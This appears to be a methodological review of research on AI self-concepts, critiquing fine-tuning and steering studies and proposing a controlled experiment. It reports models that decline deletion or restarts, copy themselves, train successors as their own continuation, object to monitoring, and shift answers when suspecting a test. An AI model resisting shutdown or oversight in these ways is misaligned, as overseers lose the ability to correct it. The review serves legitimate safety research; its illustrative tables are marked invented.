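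Hao and Ho's main text reports larger effects than their table in every case but the family. In the text, models taught that they are their weights declined deletion 45 points more often than the original models, but in the table the difference is only 18 points (from 53% to 71%). The text also gives rises of 52 points for the process (32 in the table), 27 for the family (43), 8 for the goal (0) and 24 for the preferences (−6).

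The published figures are instead close to the gap between each variant and the average of the other four. For deletion of the weights, that average is 24%, so the gap is 47 points. This comparison is reasonable because the other variants are matched controls, with the same amount of training in the same format. But it doesn't measure a rise from the original model. More than half of the gap comes from the other variants becoming, on average, more willing to accept deletion.

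Resistance fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal threatened something the model had not learned to identify with. Models taught that they are a family nearly stopped objecting to the deletion of their weights. But models taught that they are a running process objected more often to three of the other four proposals, and those taught that they are their preferences objected much more often to retiring the family.

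The averages also hide some odd results. The original Gemma declined every restart, but after training to describe itself as its running process, it declined only 22%, the opposite of the intended effect. The original gpt-oss usually refused to answer when asked about deleting its weights, so only nine of its 64 responses reached a decision.

### From a definition to a decision

The training text defined when the self ends but did not include the claim that ending is bad. The models must have added that assumption themselves, perhaps from the many human texts in which people try to stay alive. Other scenarios suggest that they applied the definitions with some consistency. In one, the maintainer proposes to shut down the model and delete its parameters while another deployment takes over its work. Models taught that they are their weights approved this 74% of the time when the other deployment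 was identical and 18% when it was unrelated. Models taught that they are a running process approved 11% and 5% of the time, which fits their definition if no other process can be them.

This part of the study comes closest to reasoning. A self-concept seems to work as a premise, so changing it changes which conclusions follow. Models taught any of the four self-concepts that allow several copies approved copying themselves at rates of 42% to 53%, compared with 15% for the original models. When they configured a successor, models taught that they are a family, a goal or a set of preferences trained it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, while the original models nearly always trained it to follow the operator.

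These choices matter for safety, but they don't measure how well a model reasons. The main scenarios state that both options meet the task's requirements, so neither can be marked wrong. The models also chose between fixed options about a hypothetical future, and nobody checked whether they would act on those choices. The training also gave every variant a more definite self-concept than the original model had, rather than suppressing one.

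To protect the models' reasoning, Hao and Ho had each model write the reasoning in its own training examples. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if the examples leave that part empty, a model can learn to skip it and reason worse as a result. Text the model wrote itself is close to what it would have written anyway, so training on it is less likely to change how the model reasons.

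Hao and Ho conclude that the training had minimal side effects on reasoning, but neither the paper nor its appendices give scores on mathematics, science or any other test of ability. The results for Muse-Glimmer-30B suggest that this conclusion needs checking. The original model reached a decision in at least 90% of its responses in every scenario. After it was trained to describe itself as a model family, it did so in only 73% of responses about replacing its goal and 70% of those about replacing its preferences. Hao and Ho say that some of the Muse responses without a decision reached the 16,000-token limit while the model was still reasoning. The new self-concept may have made these questions harder, or the training may have made the model ramble.

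### Claiming and denying consciousness

Hao and Ho kept claims about consciousness out of their training text. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models on such claims. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) report in *When AI Says It Feels* that the models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. The models also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, but the evaluation mostly concerned alignment, so it provides little evidence about reasoning.

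Training a model to deny consciousness would be closer to suppression. Chat models usually deny it already, so there may be little to suppress, but training on denials is also a good control for training on claims of consciousness. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B both to claim consciousness and, separately, to deny it. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

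After producing this effect, the researchers fine-tuned the model again on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and it gave harmful answers less often. Training on 600 examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount. Extra training alone can't explain the reduction, because a third set, in which the assistant claims to be self-aware and able to reflect on its behaviour, didn't have the same effect.

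Weckauff and colleagues suggest that claims and denials of consciousness both present the speaker as an AI thinking about its own nature, which may strengthen the ordinary Assistant persona. But the self-awareness examples seem to do much the same and did not work as well, which makes this explanation less convincing. Whatever the explanation, if a model solved more problems after learning to deny consciousness, researchers would need to show that learning to claim it did not help just as much.

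Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour. They showed their models descriptions of a harmless and a harmful AI system and asked each model which one it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice nearly always chose the harmful one. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the harmless one every time, yet when asked each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. Training may therefore change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour, or the reverse.

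### Training indifference to shutdown

Some people would like models to stop caring about their own survival. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that this would be safer than training a self-preserving system to obey, and defines the aim precisely. Let *s* and *s*′ be two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running. If *U* is the agent's utility and *G* is how fully it has achieved its final goal, the agent is indifferent to its own existence when

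*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)

for every such pair. If the goal score is 10 with the agent running and 8 without it, the agent values its continued operation at exactly 2. If the score is 10 either way, it has no preference. An indifferent agent could still resist a shutdown that would harm its goal, so the definition removes only the extra value that an agent places on its own survival.

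Mao also predicts that training a model towards indifference would make it more honest, so that it makes fewer statements that are technically true but leave out reasons to stop using it. This prediction is a version of the hypothesis that having a self distorts judgement, and it would be fairly easy to test on a fine-tuned model.

Mao's experiment tested the style of the model's writing instead. The training set for Llama 3.1 8B contained 500 short texts. GPT-4o wrote 300 as self-descriptions by an AI that accepts its impermanence and doesn't care about future versions. Another 150 were GPT-4o's adaptations of passages from Montaigne's essays, and the other 50 were GPT-4o outputs from earlier in the project. Mao then gave the original and fine-tuned models the self-description prompt used in training and collected 100 answers from each.

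One scoring method counts word patterns, such as first-person statements about the future. The other compares each answer with 50 target texts and 50 texts expressing the opposite attitude. As a control, Mao fine-tuned the original model on 500 self-descriptions by an AI that wants to persist and grow. The table gives the similarity scores, and lower scores are closer to the target in every row except directness.

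| Quality | Original | Trained on indifference | Trained on the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation to the future | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.746 |
| Self-protection | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.648 |
| Attachment to goals | 0.952 | 0.711 | 0.818 |
| Directness | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.292 |

Training on indifference moved all four scores in the predicted direction, and every change was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the target texts included Montaigne and passages that GPT-4o wrote from the prompt used for most of the training set, so a model that had only learned to imitate its training text would also have scored well.

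GPT-4o wrote the control's training texts from nearly the same prompt as the texts that represented the opposite attitude, so training on them should have moved every score away from the target. But the scores for self-protection and attachment to goals moved towards it, by 40% and 56% as much as they did after training on indifference. Mao explains the change in attachment to goals by saying that its score responds to purposeful language in general. Elsewhere in the paper, however, purposeful language raises this score, and here it fell.

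Mao accepts that no measurement of outputs can distinguish a model without a preference for survival from one that has the preference but has learned not to express it. Mao also predicts that the fine-tuned model would show less self-preservation bias on the role-reversal benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues, but didn't run it. Because Mao didn't test the model's choices or problem solving, the experiment shows only that a model can learn to write about itself in this style.

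### Rewarding less human-like answers

Ishikawa and colleagues came closer to measuring reasoning after training away a self-representation, although they mainly wanted to know what happens when a model is allowed to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you want to continue existing?", and used 90 for training. A model produced several answers to each question, an unmodified copy scored how human-like they were, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. For comparison, the researchers flipped the sign of the reward, which made the less human-like answers more likely.

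They did this with five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training each five times in each direction. Their benchmarks covered reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), planning, truthfulness, sycophancy and several other abilities. The paper reports the score after human-like training minus the score after reversed training. The researchers had found that additional training on a specific task generally lowered performance, whatever the task, and they assumed both directions did similar damage, so the subtraction should cancel it.

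The subtraction also hides whether suppression helped or hurt compared with the original model. Suppose the original model solves 60% of a set of problems. If it solves 56% after human-like training and 58% after reversed training, the difference is −2 points. The difference is also −2 points if the two figures are 62% and 64%, even though suppression hurt in the first case and helped in the second.

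Ishikawa and colleagues emphasise that human-like training, compared with reversed training, made models more resistant to sycophancy and less biased when a question contained enough information to answer it, but also less truthful. If a self mainly distorted judgement, the models trained away from self-expression should have done better on all three measures. The researchers don't mention any gain or loss in reasoning or planning in the paper's summary.

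The sycophancy result may simply come from the content of the training questions. One of the ten question categories concerns resistance to being changed, with examples like "Do you feel resistant when your opinion is denied?" Rewarding human-like answers to such questions trains a model to stand by its opinions, and reversing the reward trains it to do the opposite. This could affect whether the model gives in to a user without any broader change in its self-representation.

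It is also unclear how much self-representation the reversed reward removed. The original models would often have denied having feelings, which left limited room for further suppression. A reply such as "As an AI, I don't fear death" also still describes the speaker in the first person. The researchers switched off written reasoning in the Qwen models, so any effect on how those models check and revise a long argument would not have appeared.

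*Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) compared its fine-tuned models with the official versions, but the fine-tuning added human-like language instead of removing it. Scores on reasoning, advanced mathematics and graduate-level science changed little, and most of the overall loss came from a test of following instructions. Training a model to sound more human therefore seems to do little harm to its reasoning, but this doesn't show that removing self-reference would be equally harmless.

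No study seems to have trained a model to stop referring to itself and then compared its reasoning with the original model's. The closest work, by Ishikawa and colleagues, changes emotional expression along with self-reference and reports a difference between two altered models.

### Training a model to recognise its own writing

Researchers have also tried to strengthen or scramble a model's ability to recognise its own work. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,000 examples to identify which of two summaries of a news article was their own. An older Claude model wrote the other. Both summaries appear in the user's message, so the model can't use the self-index to tell which is its own. It has to rely on style or some other feature its own summaries share.

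Tagade and colleagues suspected that emergent misalignment involves damage to the model's usual character. Most of their models could barely recognise their own summaries after training on harmful data. When asked "Who are you?", many gave dozens of different kinds of answer.

Self-recognition training reversed much of the misalignment, but so did other harmless training. On a scale where 1 is the worst, GPT-4.1's average misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 after training on any one of self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge. In Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition worked less well than the other three. Even training the model to count the words in a summary reversed some of the misalignment caused by two of the three harmful datasets.

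Self-recognition training worked better as prevention. When done before the harmful training, it was the only method that lowered all four measures of misalignment in GPT-4.1. It also never made misalignment substantially worse in the other models, while training on correct financial advice sometimes did. Tagade and colleagues take this as evidence that self-recognition training strengthens the model's character.

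In an earlier round of the project, the researchers ran a control that kept the article and the two summaries but trained the model to pick the longer summary. This hardly changed misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B or Seed-OSS-36B, so practice with the format doesn't explain the benefit in those models. The control did not work for GPT-4.1 because its summaries were consistently longer than Claude's, so picking its own summary and picking the longer one were effectively the same task. *Style, Not Self* found much the same with computer programs. GPT-4.1 may have learned a rule about length. The results from the other two models make it less likely that such a rule would protect against misalignment, but they don't rule it out.

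To weaken self-recognition, Tagade and colleagues trained models on the same summaries and question but chose the "correct" answer at random. Adding this training before or after harmful training made Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B more misaligned than harmful training alone. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so there are no scores for them.

This result suggests that self-recognition supports good behaviour, but training on random answers also teaches a model to ignore the evidence it is given. A matched control would train a model on random answers about which summary is longer. If that increased misalignment equally, the cause would be the random answers and not a confused sense of authorship. Tagade and colleagues don't report such a control. Of their four measures, only TruthfulQA has an answer key, and it tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The experiment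 therefore can't show whether the confused models also became worse at solving problems.

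## Confounds, and an experiment that would separate them

Other forms of suppression can have side effects too, as training on random answers about authorship does. A prompt or an activation edit can change how long a model reasons, how often it declines to answer or how often it makes small mistakes. Any of these can change accuracy even if self-representation plays no part in reasoning.

### Damage from the edit itself

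Steering pushes activations to values the model rarely produces in normal use, and later layers may handle these values badly whatever the direction represents. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance is lost with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be humorous" into an activation edit. Two Llama models reasoned step by step through 171 MMLU questions, with 14 different descriptions. The table gives the models' accuracy.

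| Condition | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Description in the prompt | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 73.4% |

Asking for the behaviour in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the edit caused the drop. But the prompt also changed the behaviour much less than the edit did, so perhaps a model that really became humorous would do worse at chemistry whatever method was used. The smaller model's results count against this, because using both methods together changed its behaviour more than Auto Steer alone did and left its accuracy higher, at 52.9%.

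The damage varied widely between descriptions. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its score at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational and accessible left it at 24.7%, about chance. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it gave no answer in the required format, so some of the loss may come from missing or misformatted answers. They also tested only the tool's default strength, and weaker steering might have done less damage.

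An edit meant to leave most text alone can still cause damage. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested a method that measures each token's position along an honesty direction and moves any token below a threshold to a fixed point on the honest side. In Llama 3.3 70B, this cut MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%. Ordinary exam text fell below the threshold in this model, so the method kept moving tokens that needed no correction. A variant that moves each token in proportion to its distance below the threshold scored 78.9%. Experiments that edit a self-direction should therefore record how far the edit moves activations on neutral problems, where it is supposed to matter least.

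Researchers often try to avoid damaging a model's general ability by choosing a steering strength that keeps its score on a general benchmark close to normal, as Kim and colleagues did with MMLU when they steered models towards claiming consciousness. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is enough. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along seven directions, including sycophancy and survival instinct, and kept only settings that lost no more than three points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark not used to choose the settings, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 problems, and just 14 of the 56 individual results showed a reliable fall, but the average loss was still far larger than the three points allowed on the other benchmarks.

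Longer reasoning could explain this difference. Suppose an edit raises the chance of an error at each step from 1% to 2%, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Accuracy on a one-step problem falls from 99% to 98%, which few experiments could detect. On a 30-step problem, it falls from 74% (0.99³⁰) to 55% (0.98³⁰). Tests such as the two-digit multiplications used with the self-index can therefore miss damage that would be obvious on harder problems. A better test would use many-step problems that the unedited model solves perhaps 50% to 80% of the time.

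### Matching the disruption

The usual matched control repeats the edit along a random direction, which works well when the effect is very large. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered a small Qwen model from English to Chinese, and 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random shifts of the same length. Effects on reasoning are likely to be a few points at most, so a weak control could easily mislead.

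One random direction is not enough, because it may have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment on story generation in which the random direction changed the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Testing 20 or more random directions would show how much such effects vary and whether the self-direction's effect is unusual by comparison.

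Shifts of equal length can also disrupt a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjust the strength of each control until it changes the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by a set amount. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token *t* probability *p*(*t*) without the edit and *q*(*t*) with it, then

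KL = Σ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

averaged over prompts and positions. Luo and colleagues aim for about 0.10. If a model had given two tokens a probability of 50% each, a change to 71% and 29% would produce roughly this value.

Luo and colleagues also try a control that keeps the original texts. A steering direction usually comes from pairs of texts, one with the property and one without. They swap the two labels at random within each pair and recalculate the direction, which should preserve the method but remove the meaning. In Qwen3-14B, a direction against sycophancy had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions, but four of 320 directions with swapped labels had an even larger effect.

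The swapping had often failed to destroy the meaning. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original direction, and all four that beat the original had cosines above 0.80. If a control of this kind matches the effect of a self-direction, the researcher should check whether the two directions are largely the same.

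Raj used all three controls. The real directions raised the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.4 points, while none of the controls produced an average behavioural effect much above zero. Directions can evidently have specific effects, at least on behaviour, that strict controls do not reproduce.

Ablation is harder to match than steering because it has no strength to adjust. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction captures only about 1/64 of an activation's length, so ablating it removes almost nothing. In two runs reported in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), random ablation changed the text of 42 and 44 of 50 responses, so the control had some effect, but it hardly changed how often the studied behaviour occurred. However, a tiny change to the activations can alter the wording of a long response, so this doesn't show that the random and targeted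 ablations were equally disruptive. A safer control would shift activations along the control direction until the KL divergence matches that of the self-ablation.

### What else the direction carries

A difference of means picks up every consistent difference between two sets of texts. The Assistant Axis separates the Assistant from other characters, but it also separates sober characters from theatrical ones. In one Qwen model, recognition of its own messages depended heavily on an empty formatting block. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that a vector labelled "self-awareness" pointed partly against the direction for refusing requests.

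A researcher can remove an unwanted direction, such as the one for refusal, from the self-direction *v* by replacing *v* with *v* − (*v*·*r*) *r*, where *r* is the unwanted direction scaled to length one. The new direction is at right angles to *r*, but steering along it may still affect refusals. Raj steered models along one behaviour's direction while measuring another behaviour, 1,176 times. The cosine between the two directions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the effect, and the absolute value of the cosine was almost unrelated to the absolute size of the effect. The researcher should therefore also count refusals and measure tone and response length under each edit.

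Ablating a direction can also make a model fall back on a default behavior. When Srivastav ablated the language direction at Qwen's last layer, the share of Chinese characters in responses to Chinese prompts fell from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly switched to English. Ablating the Assistant's direction could similarly make the model write as some other speaker, and a gain in accuracy might then come from that change of speaker. Srivastav's ablation sets the component along the direction to its average value instead of zero, so the model is less likely to end up in a state it never normally enters.

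### Wording, length and extra training

Changing "your system" to "the system" can make a question longer, clearer or easier. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep the text identical and change only the role header, as in the self-index experiments. Li and colleagues also measured the effect of an irrelevant wording change by putting a sentence before each text and changing one noun in it, for example from "hospital" to "school". In models that recognised their own messages, a typical noun change shifted next-token predictions 8% as much as moving the text from a User message to an Assistant message. In models with neither a self-index nor recognition, the figure was 81%, so the role mattered little more than an arbitrary noun. Experiments that change a prompt's grammatical person could use the same comparison.

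Editing a model can change the length of its responses even when the question stays the same. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama strongly towards compassion by adding the same vector at every token, average responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Under a tight token limit, longer responses would be cut off and marked wrong. Such a limit also seems to explain why scores rose when researchers banned self-talk, since shorter reasoning was more likely to finish in time. Researchers should set a generous limit and report unfinished responses separately from wrong ones.

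Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects far from the training text. After Herbster and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, its score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. An experiment that trains away a self-concept therefore needs to compare the resulting model with both the original and a copy given the same amount of training on another subject.

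Herbster and colleagues also found that an honesty direction from the original model still raised honesty after the harmful training. If self-directions are equally stable, one extracted before training could help show how far training moved the self-representation.

### Noticing the test

A model might guess that someone is testing it and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. Questions about its own replacement probably raise this suspicion more than multiplication problems do. Suppressing self-representation could also reduce the suspicion, since a model needs some representation of itself to suspect that it is being tested. Its answers would then change on self-relevant problems and stay the same on neutral ones, just as they would if suppression had removed a bias.

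Migliarini and colleagues dealt with this in their replacement benchmark by suppressing a direction for awareness of being evaluated. A suppression experiment could apply the same edit in every condition. If removing the self-direction still had the same effect, and a separate measurement showed that test awareness had fallen, then test awareness would be an unlikely cause.

The neutral problems should also look as much like tests as the self-relevant ones do. A question about replacing another company's AI system would be a better neutral problem than an arithmetic question. Searching the written reasoning for remarks about being tested also helps, but a model may treat a problem as a likely test without mentioning it.

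### Asking the model is a weak check

Asking a model about itself may not show whether suppression worked. The bans on self-talk and the self-index experiments suggest that a model can stop saying "I", or fail to claim its own messages, while still representing those messages as its own.

In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad tested what models' reports about their internal states depend on. The test works as follows:

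1. Steer a model towards joy, anger, fear or calm, and record its answers to introspective questions.
2. Switch the steering off and ask the model how it would answer if steered towards one of these states, say joy.
3. Include example answers in the prompt that really came from another state, say anger.
4. Measure how many words the report shares with the anger answers, and subtract the overlap with the joy answers.

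A positive result means that the report was closer to the wrong state.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| From the wrong state | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

In all three models, the examples shifted the report towards the wrong state. The shifts are small compared with the scores of −0.75 to −0.96 for answers from a model actually steered towards the right state. The shift disappeared when the prompt attributed the examples to the correct state. When the prompt falsely attributed them to the state in question, the shift was clear in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

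Nobody was steering the models when they wrote these reports, so they had no joy or anger to describe, and relying on the examples was reasonable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a steered model would misreport its state.

Konrad's formal argument applies more widely. Suppose a model's reports come from reading its internal state. A second model that reads only the prompt could, in principle, give the same reports with the same frequencies. A researcher can't distinguish the two from accurate reports alone, and has to change the internal state while keeping the prompt fixed, then change the prompt while keeping the state fixed.

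Even then, the edit in a suppression experiment may make the word "you" less likely without removing the self-index, so that the model stops answering "you" when asked who wrote a message. The number-guessing game is a better check because the model is never asked who wrote a message.

A classifier that reads the activations can provide another check. It should be trained on the edited activations, since one trained before the edit may fail only because it relied on the removed direction. If the new classifier can still tell the model's messages from messages written by others, the information has survived. This can happen when the edit covers only one layer and later layers rebuild what it removed. *From Behavior to Mechanism* avoids this problem by ablating its direction at all 80 layers.

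### The crossed design

An experiment can control for several of these confounds at once by having the same model solve self-relevant and neutral problems under two different edits. One edit ablates a self-direction, and the other is a matched control that causes the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The self-direction could be the persona direction or the set of directions that carry the self-index, but each needs its own experiment. The edits must also apply to the tokens the model generates, which the self-index experiments did not edit.

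The self-relevant problems need correct answers. The replacement decision has one if the prompt states a rule, such as "replace the current system if the new one's average score is at least one point higher". In the self-relevant version, the current system is the model itself, and in the neutral version it is another company's AI system. Both versions use the same figures and rule. The rule should favour replacement in half the problems, because otherwise a model that always recommended replacement, or always recommended against it, would get a misleading score.

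Here is one possible set of results. All the accuracies in this example are invented.

| Edit | Self-relevant problems | Neutral problems |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction ablated | 66% | 78% |
| Matched control | 58% | 78% |

The specific effect is the difference on self-relevant problems minus the difference on neutral ones:

(66 − 58) − (78 − 78) = 8 points.

Each difference compares the same questions under two edits, so differences in wording between the two kinds of problem cancel out. The subtraction also removes any damage that affects both kinds equally. The next table, also invented, shows other possible results. Each pair gives accuracy under self-ablation, then under the control.

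| Pattern | Self-relevant | Neutral | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation removes a bias | 66 / 58 | 78 / 78 | +8 |
| Ablation removes a bias and does general damage | 62 / 58 | 74 / 78 | +8 |
| Ablation does general damage only | 50 / 58 | 70 / 78 | 0 |
| The model needs the self for self-relevant problems | 50 / 58 | 78 / 78 | −8 |
| No effect | 58 / 58 | 78 / 78 | 0 |

The second row shows why neutral problems are necessary. With only the self-relevant problems, the benefit would appear to be four points. An unedited run is also worth including, because the table would not reveal damage that both edits caused equally.

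If self-representation helps with long reasoning in general, ablating it should also lower accuracy on long neutral problems, which would look like general damage. To distinguish the two, the experiment could give the model half-finished working that contains an error, sometimes in its own earlier message and sometimes in the user's. General damage should lower accuracy in both cases, but if the model uses its self-representation to find its own mistakes, accuracy should fall more when the working is in its own message.

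The experiment also has to detect when a model improves because it can no longer identify which system is its own. It could include some problems that require the average score of "your system". A model that had only lost its bias would still answer these correctly, while one that could not identify its own system would not.

The subtraction assumes that damage lowers accuracy by the same number of points on both kinds of problem, which is doubtful when one starts at 58% and the other at 78%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-image dataset, deals with a similar gap by comparing changes in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. On this scale, a fall from 58% to 50% is 0.32 and a fall from 78% to 70% is 0.42, so the general-damage row would show a specific benefit of 0.10 instead of zero. The first row's benefit is 0.34 in log-odds, so it appears on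 both scales. Choosing neutral problems with the same starting accuracy would mostly avoid the issue.

### How many problems are enough

Researchers usually want an experiment to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it would detect a real change of the chosen size four times in five, and would report a change one time in twenty if there were none. For a change of two points when accuracy is close to 80%, with different problems under each edit, the number needed per edit is

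*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.02² ≈ 6,300.

Using the same problems under both edits reduces this considerably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula for paired comparisons. Only the answers that flip, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, show which edit did better. If 10% of answers flip,

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 2,000.

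About 200 of the 2,000 answers would then flip, and a two-point gain would mean roughly 120 flips to right and 80 to wrong.

The specific effect compares two differences, so it is noisier than either. If 10% of answers flip on both kinds of problem, detecting a specific effect of two points takes about 3,900 problems of each kind. Detecting the invented eight-point effect would take only about 360 of each if 20% of answers flipped on self-relevant problems and 10% on neutral ones.

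With only 200 paired problems and 10% flips, an experiment would detect a change of about six points four times in five, and smaller changes less often. Research on long-video question answering has the same problem. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates that comparisons with 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points, while the reported gains are between one and five.

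These numbers assume that the problems are independent. Thousands of replacement decisions written from a few templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent problems, because a model that misreads one template may fail every problem made from it. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a public ranking. The benchmark could not reliably detect four of the gaps if every question counted as independent, and six after accounting for correlation between questions on the same subject.

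Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, which is to take the sample size for an unpaired test and reduce it to account for the correlation between the two sets of answers. Some calculators give a sample size that doesn't include the variation in both sets, so the shortcut gives about half the number of problems needed. In one example, it gives 515 problems when the correct number is 1,028.

### Showing that nothing changed

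Failing to detect a change does not show that there is none, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) emphasises for models shrunk to save memory. A small enough experiment will never find a significant difference. If both edits scored 78% on 200 neutral problems, with 10% of answers flipping, the data would still be compatible with a loss or gain of more than three points.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that before seeing the data, researchers must choose the smallest effect they would care about. They can then claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that distance of zero.

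Suppose the margin is two points and the experiment has 2,000 paired problems, of which 10% flip. The 90% interval then extends about 1.2 points either side of the result. If ablation lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, the interval runs from −1.7 to +0.7, and the researchers can rule out any change as large as two points. If it lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, the interval runs from −2.4 to just below zero, so the result fails the equivalence test. It also fails the ordinary two-sided test for a difference at the 5% level, because the 95% interval includes zero. The experiment is inconclusive and needs more problems.

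Raj applied a one-sided version of this idea to steering. A setting passed only if the interval for each benchmark excluded losses larger than the permitted one. With a permitted loss of one point, 24 settings passed at first, but only nine of them passed again on new questions. Raj cautions that wide intervals may partly explain the drop, since each benchmark had at most 1,500 questions.

If the true effect is zero and 10% of answers flip, an equivalence test with a two-point margin needs about 2,100 paired problems for 80% power. The crossed experiment would need about 4,300 problems of each kind to show that the specific effect is within two points of zero.
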